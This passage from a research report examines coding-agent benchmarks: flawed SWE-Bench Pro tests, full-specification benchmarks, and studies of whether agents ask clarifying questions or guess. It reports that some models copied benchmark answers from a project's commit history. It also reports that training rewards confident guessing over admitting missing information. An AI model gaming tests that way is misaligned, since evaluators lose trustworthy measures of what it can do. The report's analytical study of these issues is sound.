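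| Misleading prompt | It points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Agents that follow the instructions fail |

The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. That 5.3-point difference could account for most of the 6.7-point gap between the two totals. The reviews therefore seem to differ more on how thorough a test should be than on which requests are underspecified.

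Adding requirements to a prompt can make it misleading, because the added text may be wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose text specified one space where the hidden test required two. The independent auditor found a different problem in flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its developers had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the tests they wrote at the time required the mistaken behavior. They later corrected the code, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

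Listing the interface doesn't completely solve the problem of names either. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a private helper function from the original solution. The agent failed because it had put the same logic directly into the main code. The interface section covers public functions, so a writer following the format would have had no reason to mention the helper.

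The example comes from Datacurve, which has an interest in the result because it makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. By its count, SWE-Bench Pro's tests wrongly rejected solutions 24% of the time and wrongly accepted them 8.5% of the time. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives an overall error rate of 32%, roughly the sum of the two, so both are probably percentages of all the attempts Datacurve reviewed. If so, wrong rejections were nearly three times as common as wrong acceptances, even though Scale AI had written the requirements specifically to prevent wrong rejections.

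Scores had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. The top score means the best model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are not broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests could explain up to 69 of these, the number of tasks whose main fault was low coverage. The model passed at least 36 others despite a strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading instruction. It may have guessed correctly, seen the project in training or copied the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark in June 2026 because some models had copied the answer from the project's commit history, The Decoder reported.

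OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). It named no replacement but called for benchmarks that experienced developers build for the purpose. It argued that tests written to check one particular change are a poor basis for judging every possible solution. On this view, the mistake came before anyone wrote the requirements, because Scale AI's writers started from tests of one solution and tried to describe them fairly. It may be easier to decide on the required behaviour first and then write tests that check only that behaviour, although *TestJack* found underspecified tasks in DeepSWE, which suggests that this approach does not always work.

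### Ambiguity that the codebase resolves

The codebase can supply a requirement that the task text omits. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each codebase so that they could distinguish resolvable ambiguity from true underspecification. An ambiguity is resolvable if an agent can settle it by studying nearby code and the project's conventions. A task is truly underspecified if its tests enforce something that the agent could not reasonably infer from either the text or the code.

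Suppose a task asks for a function that exports bookings but doesn't specify a date format. If the project's six existing export functions all write 2026-07-08, the new one should too, and a test that requires this format is fair. If three of them write 08/07/2026 instead, the agent has no good reason to prefer either format. If the project has never exported a date, there is no existing format to follow. In the last two cases, a test that accepts only one format penalises agents for an unlucky guess.

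A single request can contain both kinds of gap, as the scikit-learn issue about the ignored `copy` setting does. An agent that studied the project might find that its maintainers usually warn people before removing a setting, which would make their decision fairly predictable. The agent would be much less likely to work out the exact wording that the hidden test required.

Someone screening a task can list what the tests enforce, cross out whatever the task's text already states, and then search the codebase for each remaining requirement. Only the requirements for which they find no answer, or several, need to be added to the text. Adding the others would spare the agent from learning how the project does things, which is an ordinary part of a programmer's job.

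The boundary still depends on what counts as a reasonable inference. One reviewer may expect an agent to find a convention used in a single distant file, while another may think this unfair. Running the code can't resolve that disagreement, because it doesn't show how much of the code an agent should be expected to read.

A new project has no existing code to settle such questions, so avoiding guesses by specifying the missing requirements takes much more writing.

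### Complete specifications for new software

A new project can need far more written requirements than a bug fix. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gives the agent an empty folder and a document from which to build one of 104 existing Python libraries. The documents average about 18,800 tokens, or roughly 14,000 words of ordinary English, compared with 195 words for the average SWE-bench issue.

Annotators wrote each document from the finished library. They first ran a program that listed every class and function with its inputs, then described what each one does. The document also gives the library's purpose, the other software it needs, its folder structure and sometimes worked examples. Experts checked the text against the code. The team then let agents attempt each task, and a senior engineer examined every failed test to see whether the document had caused the failure.

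The researchers grade the agent's version by running the original library's tests on it. The score is the average share of tests passed, which is much more generous than SWE-bench's rule that every test must pass. In December 2025, the best agent scored 40.2% but passed every test for only three of the 104 libraries. Scores have since risen, and *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 75.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.8%. The same table gives them 79.2% and 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, so Opus 5 now scores nearly as high when building a library from a full specification as when changing existing code, although the two scoring rules differ.

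Even these documents may not contain everything the tests require. When the best agent of December 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 working in Claude Code) could also see the tests, its score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and it completed 18 libraries instead of three. Visible tests supply any missing requirements, but they also let an agent check its work as it goes, so gaps in the documents account for roughly 19 points at most. The agent still fell about 40 points short of a perfect score with every test visible, and most of that shortfall must come from difficulty in building the software. On the largest libraries, it scored only 35.6% with visible tests.

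*Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the model even more information in its benchmark, DevEval. The benchmark has 22 small projects in four groups of programming languages, with group averages between 276 and 617 lines of code. For the coding task, the model receives a requirements document, diagrams of the classes and how they interact, and a plan of all the files. It then writes the files one by one, in an order the researchers worked out from the dependencies between files.

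| | NL2Repo-Bench | DevEval (coding task) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Description of every class and function, required packages, folder structure | Requirements document, design diagrams, file plan |
| What it must work out | The code inside each part and how the parts work together | The code inside each planned file |
| Grading | Share of the original library's tests passed | Share of unit tests and acceptance tests passed |
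| Best score at release | 40.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 7.1% of acceptance tests, 8.0% of unit tests (GPT-4-Turbo) |

The DevEval scores date from 2024 and are weak evidence about current agents. The benchmark's design is still useful because it separates stages of the work. In another of its tasks, the model produces the diagrams and file plan from the requirements document, and a second language model judges the result because there is no single correct design to test against. The model does not have to write the requirements document at any stage.

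The tasks include so much detail to make grading possible. *E2EDev* (2025), another benchmark for complete programs, criticises earlier ones for specifications so vague that nobody could verify whether the software met the user's needs. Its own 46 tasks contain 244 requirements, with 703 behavioural tests to check them.

Software can now do part of the checking. The pipeline in *From Repositories to Training Environments* has produced 10,159 building tasks for training agents, similar to those in NL2Repo-Bench. It compares each specification with the names that the tests import, and sends the specification back for revision if any name is missing. This would have caught the missing name `get_annotation` in pylint-4551, but not the missing decision in the scikit-learn issue, because a specification can include every imported name and still omit behaviour that the tests require.

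The pipeline's other main check confirms that the original program passes the tests and an empty folder fails them, but it doesn't involve the specification. For 4,582 of the tasks, none of five attempts by a strong model was good enough to keep as training data. Those tasks may be hard, or their specifications may be incomplete, and the checks can't distinguish the two.

### What a full specification leaves untested

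Deng and colleagues say they gave the models full details to measure how well the models implement a change, not how well they resolve ambiguity. They add that real tasks can be underspecified and that the setting without requirements might be worth studying. NL2Repo-Bench and DevEval's coding task don't measure how well models resolve ambiguity either. A client who already has a detailed and correct specification can learn something from these scores about whether an agent could build the software.

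Few clients provide a specification that describes every function. The NL2Repo-Bench annotators could do so because the library already existed, and they could read or run its code whenever they were unsure what it should do. The owner of the booking business has no finished site to consult, and would first have to make the decisions that Brooks considered the hardest part of building software. In these benchmarks, someone has already made those decisions before the agent starts.

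Hiding the requirements again is not enough either, because the statement-only runs of SWE-Bench Pro gave the agent nobody to ask. GPT-5's score of 8.4% therefore measures how often it solved the task in a way that happened to match the tests, which is a different skill from finding out what someone wants. SWE-Clar comes closer to separating the two skills, since one of its conditions gives the agent complete requirements for tasks that otherwise start with gaps.

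Benchmarks with full specifications can even penalise agents for consulting the user. *NL2Repo-Bench* found that in 84.5% of tasks, GPT-5 never declared the work finished. It tended to stop and wait for a reply, for example by asking whether to continue after setting up the folders. No reply could come, and GPT-5 scored only 21.7%. Because the document was complete, GPT-5 had little reason to ask permission, so the low score is a fair measure of how well it works alone. But it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have asked about refunds if the document had left them out.

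## Testing whether an agent asks or guesses

Researchers can test whether an agent asks or guesses by removing details from a complete issue. They give the agent the shortened issue and give the full one to a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions. Because they know what is missing and that the simulated user can supply it, they can check whether the agent asks and whether the answers help.

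### One issue under three conditions

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, built such a test from all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a brief summary of each issue. Its instructions are to convey the general problem and leave out the details that a coding agent would need to solve it.
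2. Another copy of GPT-4o plays the person who reported the issue. It holds the full text, the developers' discussion and the names of the files that need changing. It answers from this material or replies that it doesn't have the information.
3. A coding agent attempts the task under three conditions. In *Full*, it receives the complete issue and the discussion but cannot ask questions. In *Hidden*, it receives only the summary and cannot ask questions. In *Interaction*, it receives the summary and can question the simulated user up to three times.
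4. SWE-bench's tests decide whether the agent's change is correct.

One of the summaries comes from astropy, a Python library for astronomy. It describes a method that fails when it receives bytes, although a similar method accepts both bytes and text. The summary doesn't name the failing method. When Claude Sonnet 4 asked which one it was, the simulated user answered `Header.fromstring`.

The codebase and tests are the same in all three conditions, so the drop in resolve rate from Full to Hidden measures how much worse an agent does when it silently guesses the missing detail. The rise from Hidden to Interaction measures how much of that loss it recovers by asking.

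In the Interaction condition, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told the agent in its prompt that the user had held back useful details and that it must ask for them. They required this because most models otherwise asked almost nothing. The condition therefore measures how well an agent obtains and uses answers when told to ask. A separate experiment, described below, tested whether agents notice missing details without being told.

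### How much asking recovers

The researchers tested six models in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. Three were Claude models from Anthropic, and three were *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Every model resolved significantly more issues in Interaction than in Hidden, and significantly more in Full than in Interaction.

The table gives the Interaction results, split by whether the agent obtained the names of the files it needed to change. The last column is the average of the two resolve rates before it, weighted by how often each case occurred.

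| Model | Runs in which it got file names | Resolved without them | Resolved with them | All Interaction runs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 60.8% | 67.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 18.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9.0% | 37.9% | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.7% | 24.8% | 36.9% | 27.8% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30.7% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 7.3% |
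| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

Sonnet 4's resolve rate in Interaction was 89% of its rate in Full, which puts its Full rate at about 69%. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 both reached about 80% of their Full rates, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 54%. According to the first version of *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Haiku gained the most from asking, improving on its Hidden rate by 74%. It therefore resolved roughly 16% of the issues in Hidden, 28% in Interaction and 35% in Full.

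Haiku lost about 19 points without the detail and recovered about 12 of them by asking. This brought it to 80% of its Full rate but closed only 63% of the gap. The share of the gap closed is the more useful figure, because a strong model can come close to its Full rate without asking anything.

*Ambig-SWE*'s rates of 37.94% and 59.52% for Sonnet 3.5 both come from Interaction runs, in which the agent asked questions. The runs differ in whether the agent obtained file names, and the higher figure covers fewer than 50 issues. The gap between the rates therefore doesn't measure the effect of asking, although *The Silent Guessing Problem* (2026), a blog post, presents these widely copied figures as the results of working silently and of being able to ask. The benefit of file names is also uncertain, because the agent chose when to ask for them and may have done so on easier tasks. Qwen 3 Coder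 did slightly worse when it had them.

The resolve rates in the paper's text also don't match its table for the two strongest models. The text gives 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Sonnet 4, but in the table both of Qwen's rates are above 46% and both of Sonnet 4's are above 60%, so neither pair can average to the figure in the text. The figures in the text may be left over from earlier runs. The discrepancy changes the ranking, since Qwen leads by about four points in the text and Sonnet 4 leads by about seven in the table. For Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku, the text and table agree to within about a point.

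Asking did not save the agents any work. Sonnet 4 took 75 steps on average when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't, while Qwen took about 65 either way. Qwen sometimes got a file's name from the user and then searched the codebase for that file anyway.

### Whether agents notice the gap

In the detection experiment, the agent received either the full issue or the summary and could decide whether to ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used one of three prompts to encourage it to ask. The neutral prompt told it to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise to go ahead. The moderate prompt told it to check carefully for missing details and to skip questions only if it was absolutely sure it had everything. The strong prompt told it that success depended on having all the relevant details and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

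The *false-negative rate* is the share of summaries for which the agent asks no questions, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of full issues for which it does. Each cell in the table gives the false-negative rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
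| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |

Sonnet 4 was the only model that made fewer mistakes of both kinds under the strong prompt than under the neutral one. It missed 18% of the underspecified issues, down from 44%, and asked about 3% of the complete ones, down from 8%. Its overall accuracy was 89%. Sonnet 3.5 did best under the moderate prompt, at 84%, and the strong prompt only made it ask about more of the complete issues.

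The weaker models mostly changed how often they asked without getting better at choosing when to ask. Llama asked about nearly every issue under the two stronger prompts, whether or not the issue was complete, so its accuracy was close to chance. Deepseek-v2 asked less often as the prompts encouraged questions more strongly, which surprised the researchers, who could not explain it.

Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the prompts, so for the Interaction condition the researchers had to add a phase in which it could only write questions and then had to wait for the answers. It then resolved about 55% of the issues. Qwen could evidently use information from a user, but it did not ask for it unless forced to. The Interaction resolve rate alone would not have shown this.

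How much each mistake matters depends on the work. Suppose 20 of 100 bug reports are underspecified. At the rates in the table, Sonnet 3.5 under the strong prompt would ask about 18 of those 20 and roughly 29 of the 80 complete reports, so most of its interruptions would be unnecessary. Sonnet 4 would ask about 16 of the underspecified reports and only two or three of the complete ones. Now suppose all 100 requests are for new software and have important gaps. Neither model can then interrupt unnecessarily, and Sonnet 3.5 would fail to ask about 10 requests, compared with 18 for Sonnet 4.

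That comparison still overstates how well both models would build new software, because an agent in the experiment gets credit for asking any question at all. An agent that asked the owner of the booking site which payment provider to use would count as having noticed that the requirements were incomplete, even if it then guessed the entire refund policy.

The researchers also counted only the questions an agent asked in its first three turns, reasoning that models that don't ask early rarely recover later. This could be unfair to an agent that reads the code before deciding what to ask.

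### Which questions helped

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured what the agents learned using an *embedding*, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the embedding of the summary alone with that of the summary plus the user's answers. The further apart the two lists were, the more new information the answers had presumably added.

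| Model | Questions per task | Information gained | Resolved in Interaction (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.61 | 0.101 | 4.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.49 | 0.135 | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.80 | 0.136 | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.03 | 0.171 | 61.6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 4.57 | 0.142 | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.02 | 0.179 | 54.9% |

Qwen asked about 50% more questions than Sonnet 4 but gained only 5% more information on this measure. The measure is crude because it weights all details equally, whether or not the agent needs them. Gaining information also doesn't guarantee a working fix. Haiku and Sonnet 3.5 gained almost exactly the same amount, but Sonnet 3.5 resolved 12 percentage points more of the issues, presumably because it was better at coding.

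The questions show why some agents learned less. In another astropy task, according to the summary, a tool for copying documentation from one class to another didn't handle *properties*, which are values that a class computes on request. Llama asked whether there were any workarounds, and the user didn't know. Haiku asked where the tool was in the codebase, which it could have found with a text search. It also asked what exactly went wrong, which was a better question because the summary had left out the answer.

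Deepseek often asked about implementation details that a person reporting a bug would not know. Haiku tended to ask three questions whatever the issue, while the Sonnet models asked about the behaviour the user had seen and what exactly had failed. The Sonnet models usually read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, which the researchers think is why Sonnet 4 needed fewer questions than Qwen. This is plausible, but the study did not test it by making the same model ask before reading the code in some runs and after in others. The models differ in too many other ways for comparing them to settle it.

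### Giving the job of asking to a second agent

An agent that is busy fixing code may have trouble noticing that it lacks information. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) divided the work between two agents. One explores and edits the codebase, and the other reads the record of the first agent's work so far and looks for signs that the request is underspecified. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, this arrangement resolved 69.4% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

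*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the June revision of the paper, also gives the results for an agent that asks no questions and for one given the full issue. From these, readers can calculate how much of the gap between the two each arrangement closed.

| Agent | Reduced issue, no questions | Reduced issue, questions allowed | Full issue | Share of gap closed |
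|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (*Ambig-SWE*, approximate) | 16% | 28% | 35% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one agent | 54.8% | 61.2% | 70.4% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two agents | 54.8% | 69.4% | 70.4% | 94% |

Sonnet 4.5 achieved 78% of its Full rate without asking any questions, almost the same proportion as Haiku 3.5 achieved with the user's help. Haiku had to ask questions, whereas the newer agents could choose whether to, so comparing the 63% with the 41% is not a fair way to judge how well the two models use answers.

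The two-agent system asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, averaging three questions each. It resolved 66.0% of those tasks and 76.9% of the rest. The blog post compares the 76.9% with 77.6% for the silent agent, apparently on the same tasks. If so, the silent agent must have resolved only about 44% of the tasks that prompted questions, which means that asking raised the rate on those tasks from 44% to 66%, while the two systems did almost equally well on the rest. The post is a second-hand source, and its companion post contains the mistake about file names described above. But its figures for the two groups of tasks average to 69.4% when weighted by group size, which matches the result in Edwards and Schuster's abstract.

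Asking more questions did not improve the result. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, asked questions about 87% of the tasks in the same two-agent arrangement, averaging 8.7 questions. It also resolved 69.4%, compared with 72.8% with the full issue.

The single Sonnet 4.5 agent also tended to ask later than the two-agent system. It asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, when it had probably committed to a solution. The two-agent system asked 41.8% early and 43.4% in the middle, after some of the work had shown what was missing. This supports the idea that separating the jobs helps an agent notice gaps sooner, but some of the improvement may come from the extra computation a second agent uses on every task. The timing is also a reason to doubt *Ambig-SWE*'s three-turn limit, since an agent that asks most of its questions in the middle of a task could appear never to ask.

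### Starting from a single message

The summaries in *Ambig-SWE* still read like short bug reports. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) begins each of the 500 Verified tasks with a message more like the first one in a chat. A language model turns the issue's title into an opening request and removes any critical detail. The researchers checked every message by hand and changed 13%. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the user. It has access to the issue text but not the solution, the tests or the developers' comments.

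One study tested four models in each of three agent designs, with the same tools throughout, including one for messaging the user. The first design was ordinary OpenHands, and the second was the interactive version from *Ambig-SWE*. In the third, the agent fills in a form. It decides what kind of issue it has, lists the details it needs, such as the steps to reproduce a fault, and marks each one "unknown" until the user supplies it.

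| Model | OpenHands | Interactive version | Version with a form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |
| Average | 32.9% | 44.1% | 46.9% |

Agents in the ordinary OpenHands design could ask questions but rarely did, and with every model this design resolved the fewest issues. GPT-5-mini gained 20 points from the interactive version alone. Adding the form then helped three of the four models but hurt Devstral.

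To check that the conversation caused the improvement, King and Flanigan took 50 tasks and replaced all the user's later replies with a message that the user was not available. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 68% to 40%, GPT-5's from 58% to 44%, Qwen's from 38% to 26% and Devstral's from 42% to 32%. With only 50 tasks, each task counts for two points, so the differences between models are only rough estimates, but all four scores fell by at least ten points.

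A good question can bring out a requirement the user had not thought to mention. In one conversation, a function was to accept either a set (a collection without duplicates) or nothing. The agent with the form offered to convert any other collection into a set, and the user replied that the function should raise an error instead. The interactive version also asked about accepted types, but it did not ask what should happen if the caller passed a wrong type. It silently and wrongly assumed that the caller would pass a set.

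GPT-5 had the opposite problem. On a task that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions, while GPT-5 sent a long list, and the user answered only two items. GPT-5 did not return to its unanswered question about invalid inputs, and its code ignored invalid inputs when it should have raised an error. On average, GPT-5-mini did about as well as GPT-5, the better programmer, in the design with a form, at little more than a quarter of the cost.

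Agents also seem to rarely ask for clarification in ordinary use. King and Flanigan cite *SWE-chat*, a study of real coding sessions in which users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time, while agents asked for clarification 1–2% of the time. Some of those corrections presumably gave the agent information it could have asked for first.

All the models in these three studies now have successors, but the problem evidently remains. *CONTRA* (October 2026) tests models including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that agents still often miss necessary questions when the model itself decides whether to ask, even when they use Edwards and Schuster's method. The paper's own method, also called CONTRA, first collects many possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. Within the same limit of five questions, it had the best balance between asking necessary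 questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for every model tested. Its developers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

These studies also mostly judge an agent by whether its final code passes. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) scores the three stages separately, so researchers can tell whether a failure began with a missed requirement, a bad plan or faulty code.

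### How far the results apply to real requests

GPT-4o's summaries differ from most naturally vague issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with SWE-bench issues that annotators had judged underspecified, and found that the natural issues contained more code, error messages, steps to reproduce the fault, links and unfinished thoughts. On average, the summaries repeat only about 18% of the words in the full issue. The researchers did not use natural cases because those have no verified complete version, so nobody could be certain what the simulated user should answer. Some natural issues are as bare as the summaries, such as a sympy issue that contains only a request for ASCII printing of singularity functions.

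The difference probably makes the gaps easier to notice. An agent could do well on the detection test by asking whenever a request is short and abstract. That habit would not help with the scikit-learn report about the ignored `copy` setting, which links to the exact lines of code and lacks only the maintainers' decision. So agents may miss more gaps in real requests than the table suggests.

The false-negative rate is also biased in the other direction, because it counts every silence on a reduced issue as a mistake. Edwards and Schuster's system asked no questions on 31% of its tasks and still resolved about three quarters of those. *Ambig-SWE*'s detection test would have counted the whole 31% as misses, although in many cases a question would have wasted the user's time. A fairer test would count only the silences that led to a wrong result.

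The simulated user makes asking look easier than it usually is. It replies at once, never loses patience and, in *Ambig-SWE*, even knows which files to change, which few people who report bugs would know. A question uses up one of the agent's turns but has no other downside. King and Flanigan's user is more realistic in what it knows, and it also checks each reply before sending it. Human reviewers found no errors in 97.5% of 120 conversations, compared with 82.5% without the check. However, they were judging whether the user stuck to the issue text, and a real client often has no such text. The figures also don't account for users who are vague or busy.

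What models remember from training may have the opposite effect, making these tests understate how much questions would help on private code. The tasks come from public projects, and several models have memorised parts of some fixes. A model that can supply the missing details from memory has less to gain from asking. In one *Ambig-SWE* task about two-digit years in web dates, Qwen 3 Coder received only the summary. It recited several technical standards, assumed that the existing cut-off of 70 was the fault, and wrote a correct fix after looking at little of the code. It may have known the standards well, or it may have seen the project's later version in training.

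The existing code also contains many details missing from the summary, which helps explain how Sonnet 4.5 could resolve more than half of its reduced issues without asking questions. *ClarEval* (2026) removes details from short programming exercises that have no surrounding codebase. In one exercise, "organize" a list means sort it, but the direction isn't specified. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports a success rate of 8.9% on the reduced exercises and 89.0% once the agent had the missing details. The models and tasks differ from those in the SWE-bench studies, so the codebase can't account for the whole contrast with Sonnet 4.5's 54.8% and 70.4%. But the booking site has no codebase either, so the exercises are the closer comparison in this respect.

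## How training rewards guessing or asking

Developers train coding agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Issue-fixing tasks suit this method because hidden tests can score attempts automatically. But the tests score only the code, so whether an agent learns to ask questions depends on whether anyone can answer them and how much training penalises asking.

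### When nobody can answer

Suppose the booking export from earlier is in a project where neither the request nor the code settles the date format, and the hidden test accepts only one of four equally plausible formats. An agent that guesses scores 1 with probability *p* = 0.25 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. An agent that stops to ask gets no reply, leaves the function unwritten and scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher average score whenever *p* is above zero. Asking and then carrying on doesn't help, because the question uses up a turn and leaves *p* unchanged.

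Training of this kind also gives a question the same score as a wrong guess. A common method compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose that in eight attempts, the model guesses the format correctly twice, guesses wrong four times, and stops to ask twice. Training makes the correct guesses more likely, and makes the wrong guesses and the questions less likely by the same amount. If all eight attempts score 0, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the task, including that it should have asked.

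*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in general form. If a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper grade this way, including SWE-bench. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the date guess averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and stopping becomes the better choice, though the agent still wouldn't find out which format the client wants.

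### When a user can answer

Let *q* be the probability of passing once the agent has the answer, and *c* the penalty for a question. Asking earns *q* − *c* on average, so it beats guessing when *q* − *p* is greater than *c*. In the date example, suppose *q* is 0.85, because the agent may still make a coding mistake, and *c* is 0.1. Asking then earns 0.75 and guessing 0.25. If the agent could already pass 80% of the time by guessing the format, the answer would add only 0.05, which is less than the penalty, so guessing would earn more. If there is no penalty, training rewards asking whenever the answer helps at all, even if the agent could look it up.

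The same rule can discourage questions about new projects if the agent tries them one at a time. The earlier calculation had ten open decisions and a 90% chance of guessing each one correctly. This example adds a penalty of 0.05 per question and assumes flawless coding.

| Questions asked | Chance of passing | Average score after penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 48% | 0.33 |
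| 6 | 66% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.50 |

In a bug report with one open decision, the same question would raise the chance of passing from 90% to 100%, a gain worth twice the penalty for asking. In the new project, asking only one question lowers the expected score because any of the nine remaining guesses can still make the agent fail. The agent must ask at least six questions to score better than it would by asking none. Reinforcement learning builds on behavior that the agent happens to try, so an agent that usually asks nothing and occasionally asks one question could learn to stop asking, even though asking all ten would be best. Partial credit for each test passed, or a reward for each useful question, would reduce this problem.

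Everything above is an argument about which behaviour earns the most points, but only experiments can show how much real training moves a model towards that behaviour.

### What training does to asking

The clearest experiment on training without a user comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition problems, then gave them problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. The researchers instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Ordinary training cut the rate of such replies by 80% or more in some cases, and afterwards every model gave that reply on at most 2% of the researchers' own unanswerable test problems.

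They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" scored a point. The three larger models gave that reply on 73% to 90% of the unanswerable test problems, but the smallest did so on only 1%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most five percentage points on four tests and by up to ten on a fifth, which has only 40 problems. Training can therefore make a model less likely to admit that information is missing, and a modest change in the tasks can largely reverse this. But saying "I don't know" is easier than working out what to ask, and the experiment involved no programming.

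When a user is available, training's effect on how often a model asks questions depends on the type of work. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that asking almost disappeared after training on maths (0.0%) and coding (2.9%) but remained common in writing (32.7%). These figures come from runs without regularisation, an extra term that limits what training changes. The maths problems were complete and the coding requests left little to infer, so the model may have learned that questions weren't worth asking there.

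Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, come closer to real issue fixing. They trained a model with 36 billion parameters to find which functions to change to resolve an issue. Most of the issues were deliberately vague, and a simulated user had the full text. On top of the task score, the agent earned 0.05 if the user could answer all its questions from that text. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would have required extra work, such as reading code. Another reward depended on how well the agent followed the user's communication preferences.

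The trained agent asked about all the vague issues, up from half, and still rarely asked about precise ones. Rewarding only the task score barely changed the share of sessions in which the agent asked nothing hard to answer and didn't silently get the task wrong, which went from 43.7% to 42.5%. The full reward raised it to 75.6%. When the researchers removed only the reward and penalties for question quality, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't easily answer, similar to the case of free questions in the derivation. With a user available, training on results didn't stop the agent from asking questions, but it didn't teach the agent to ask good ones either.

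### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

In April 2026, Scale AI released HiL-Bench to test whether agents ask about gaps they discover while working. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) combines 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro with 150 tasks from BIRD, a set of questions answered by writing SQL database queries. Trained annotators added three to five *blockers* to each task, 1,131 in all. A blocker is a gap the agent must resolve to complete the task.

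| Kind of blocker | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | The code must warn people about an outdated function, but nothing specifies the version or the wording |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | A query must cover the "early days of the platform", which could mean almost any period |
| Contradictory information | 22% | One line asks for only the strongest confidence rating for each vulnerability, another for every rating |

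The annotators could change the codebase or database as well as the request, so many blockers aren't visible at the start. To check this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests without access to the databases. It uncovered 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself.

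Each blocker had to meet seven criteria. It had to be realistic, fit the task naturally, prevent a correct solution, and be independent of the task's other blockers. Its answer had to be single and exact, hard to guess or find by searching, and absent from the agent's environment. An obvious default, such as three retries, was not acceptable. Every task went through five or six rounds of independent human review. The team also ran models on each task and kept it only if the models passed at most 5% of the time without help and at least one passed close to 90% of the time with all the answers.

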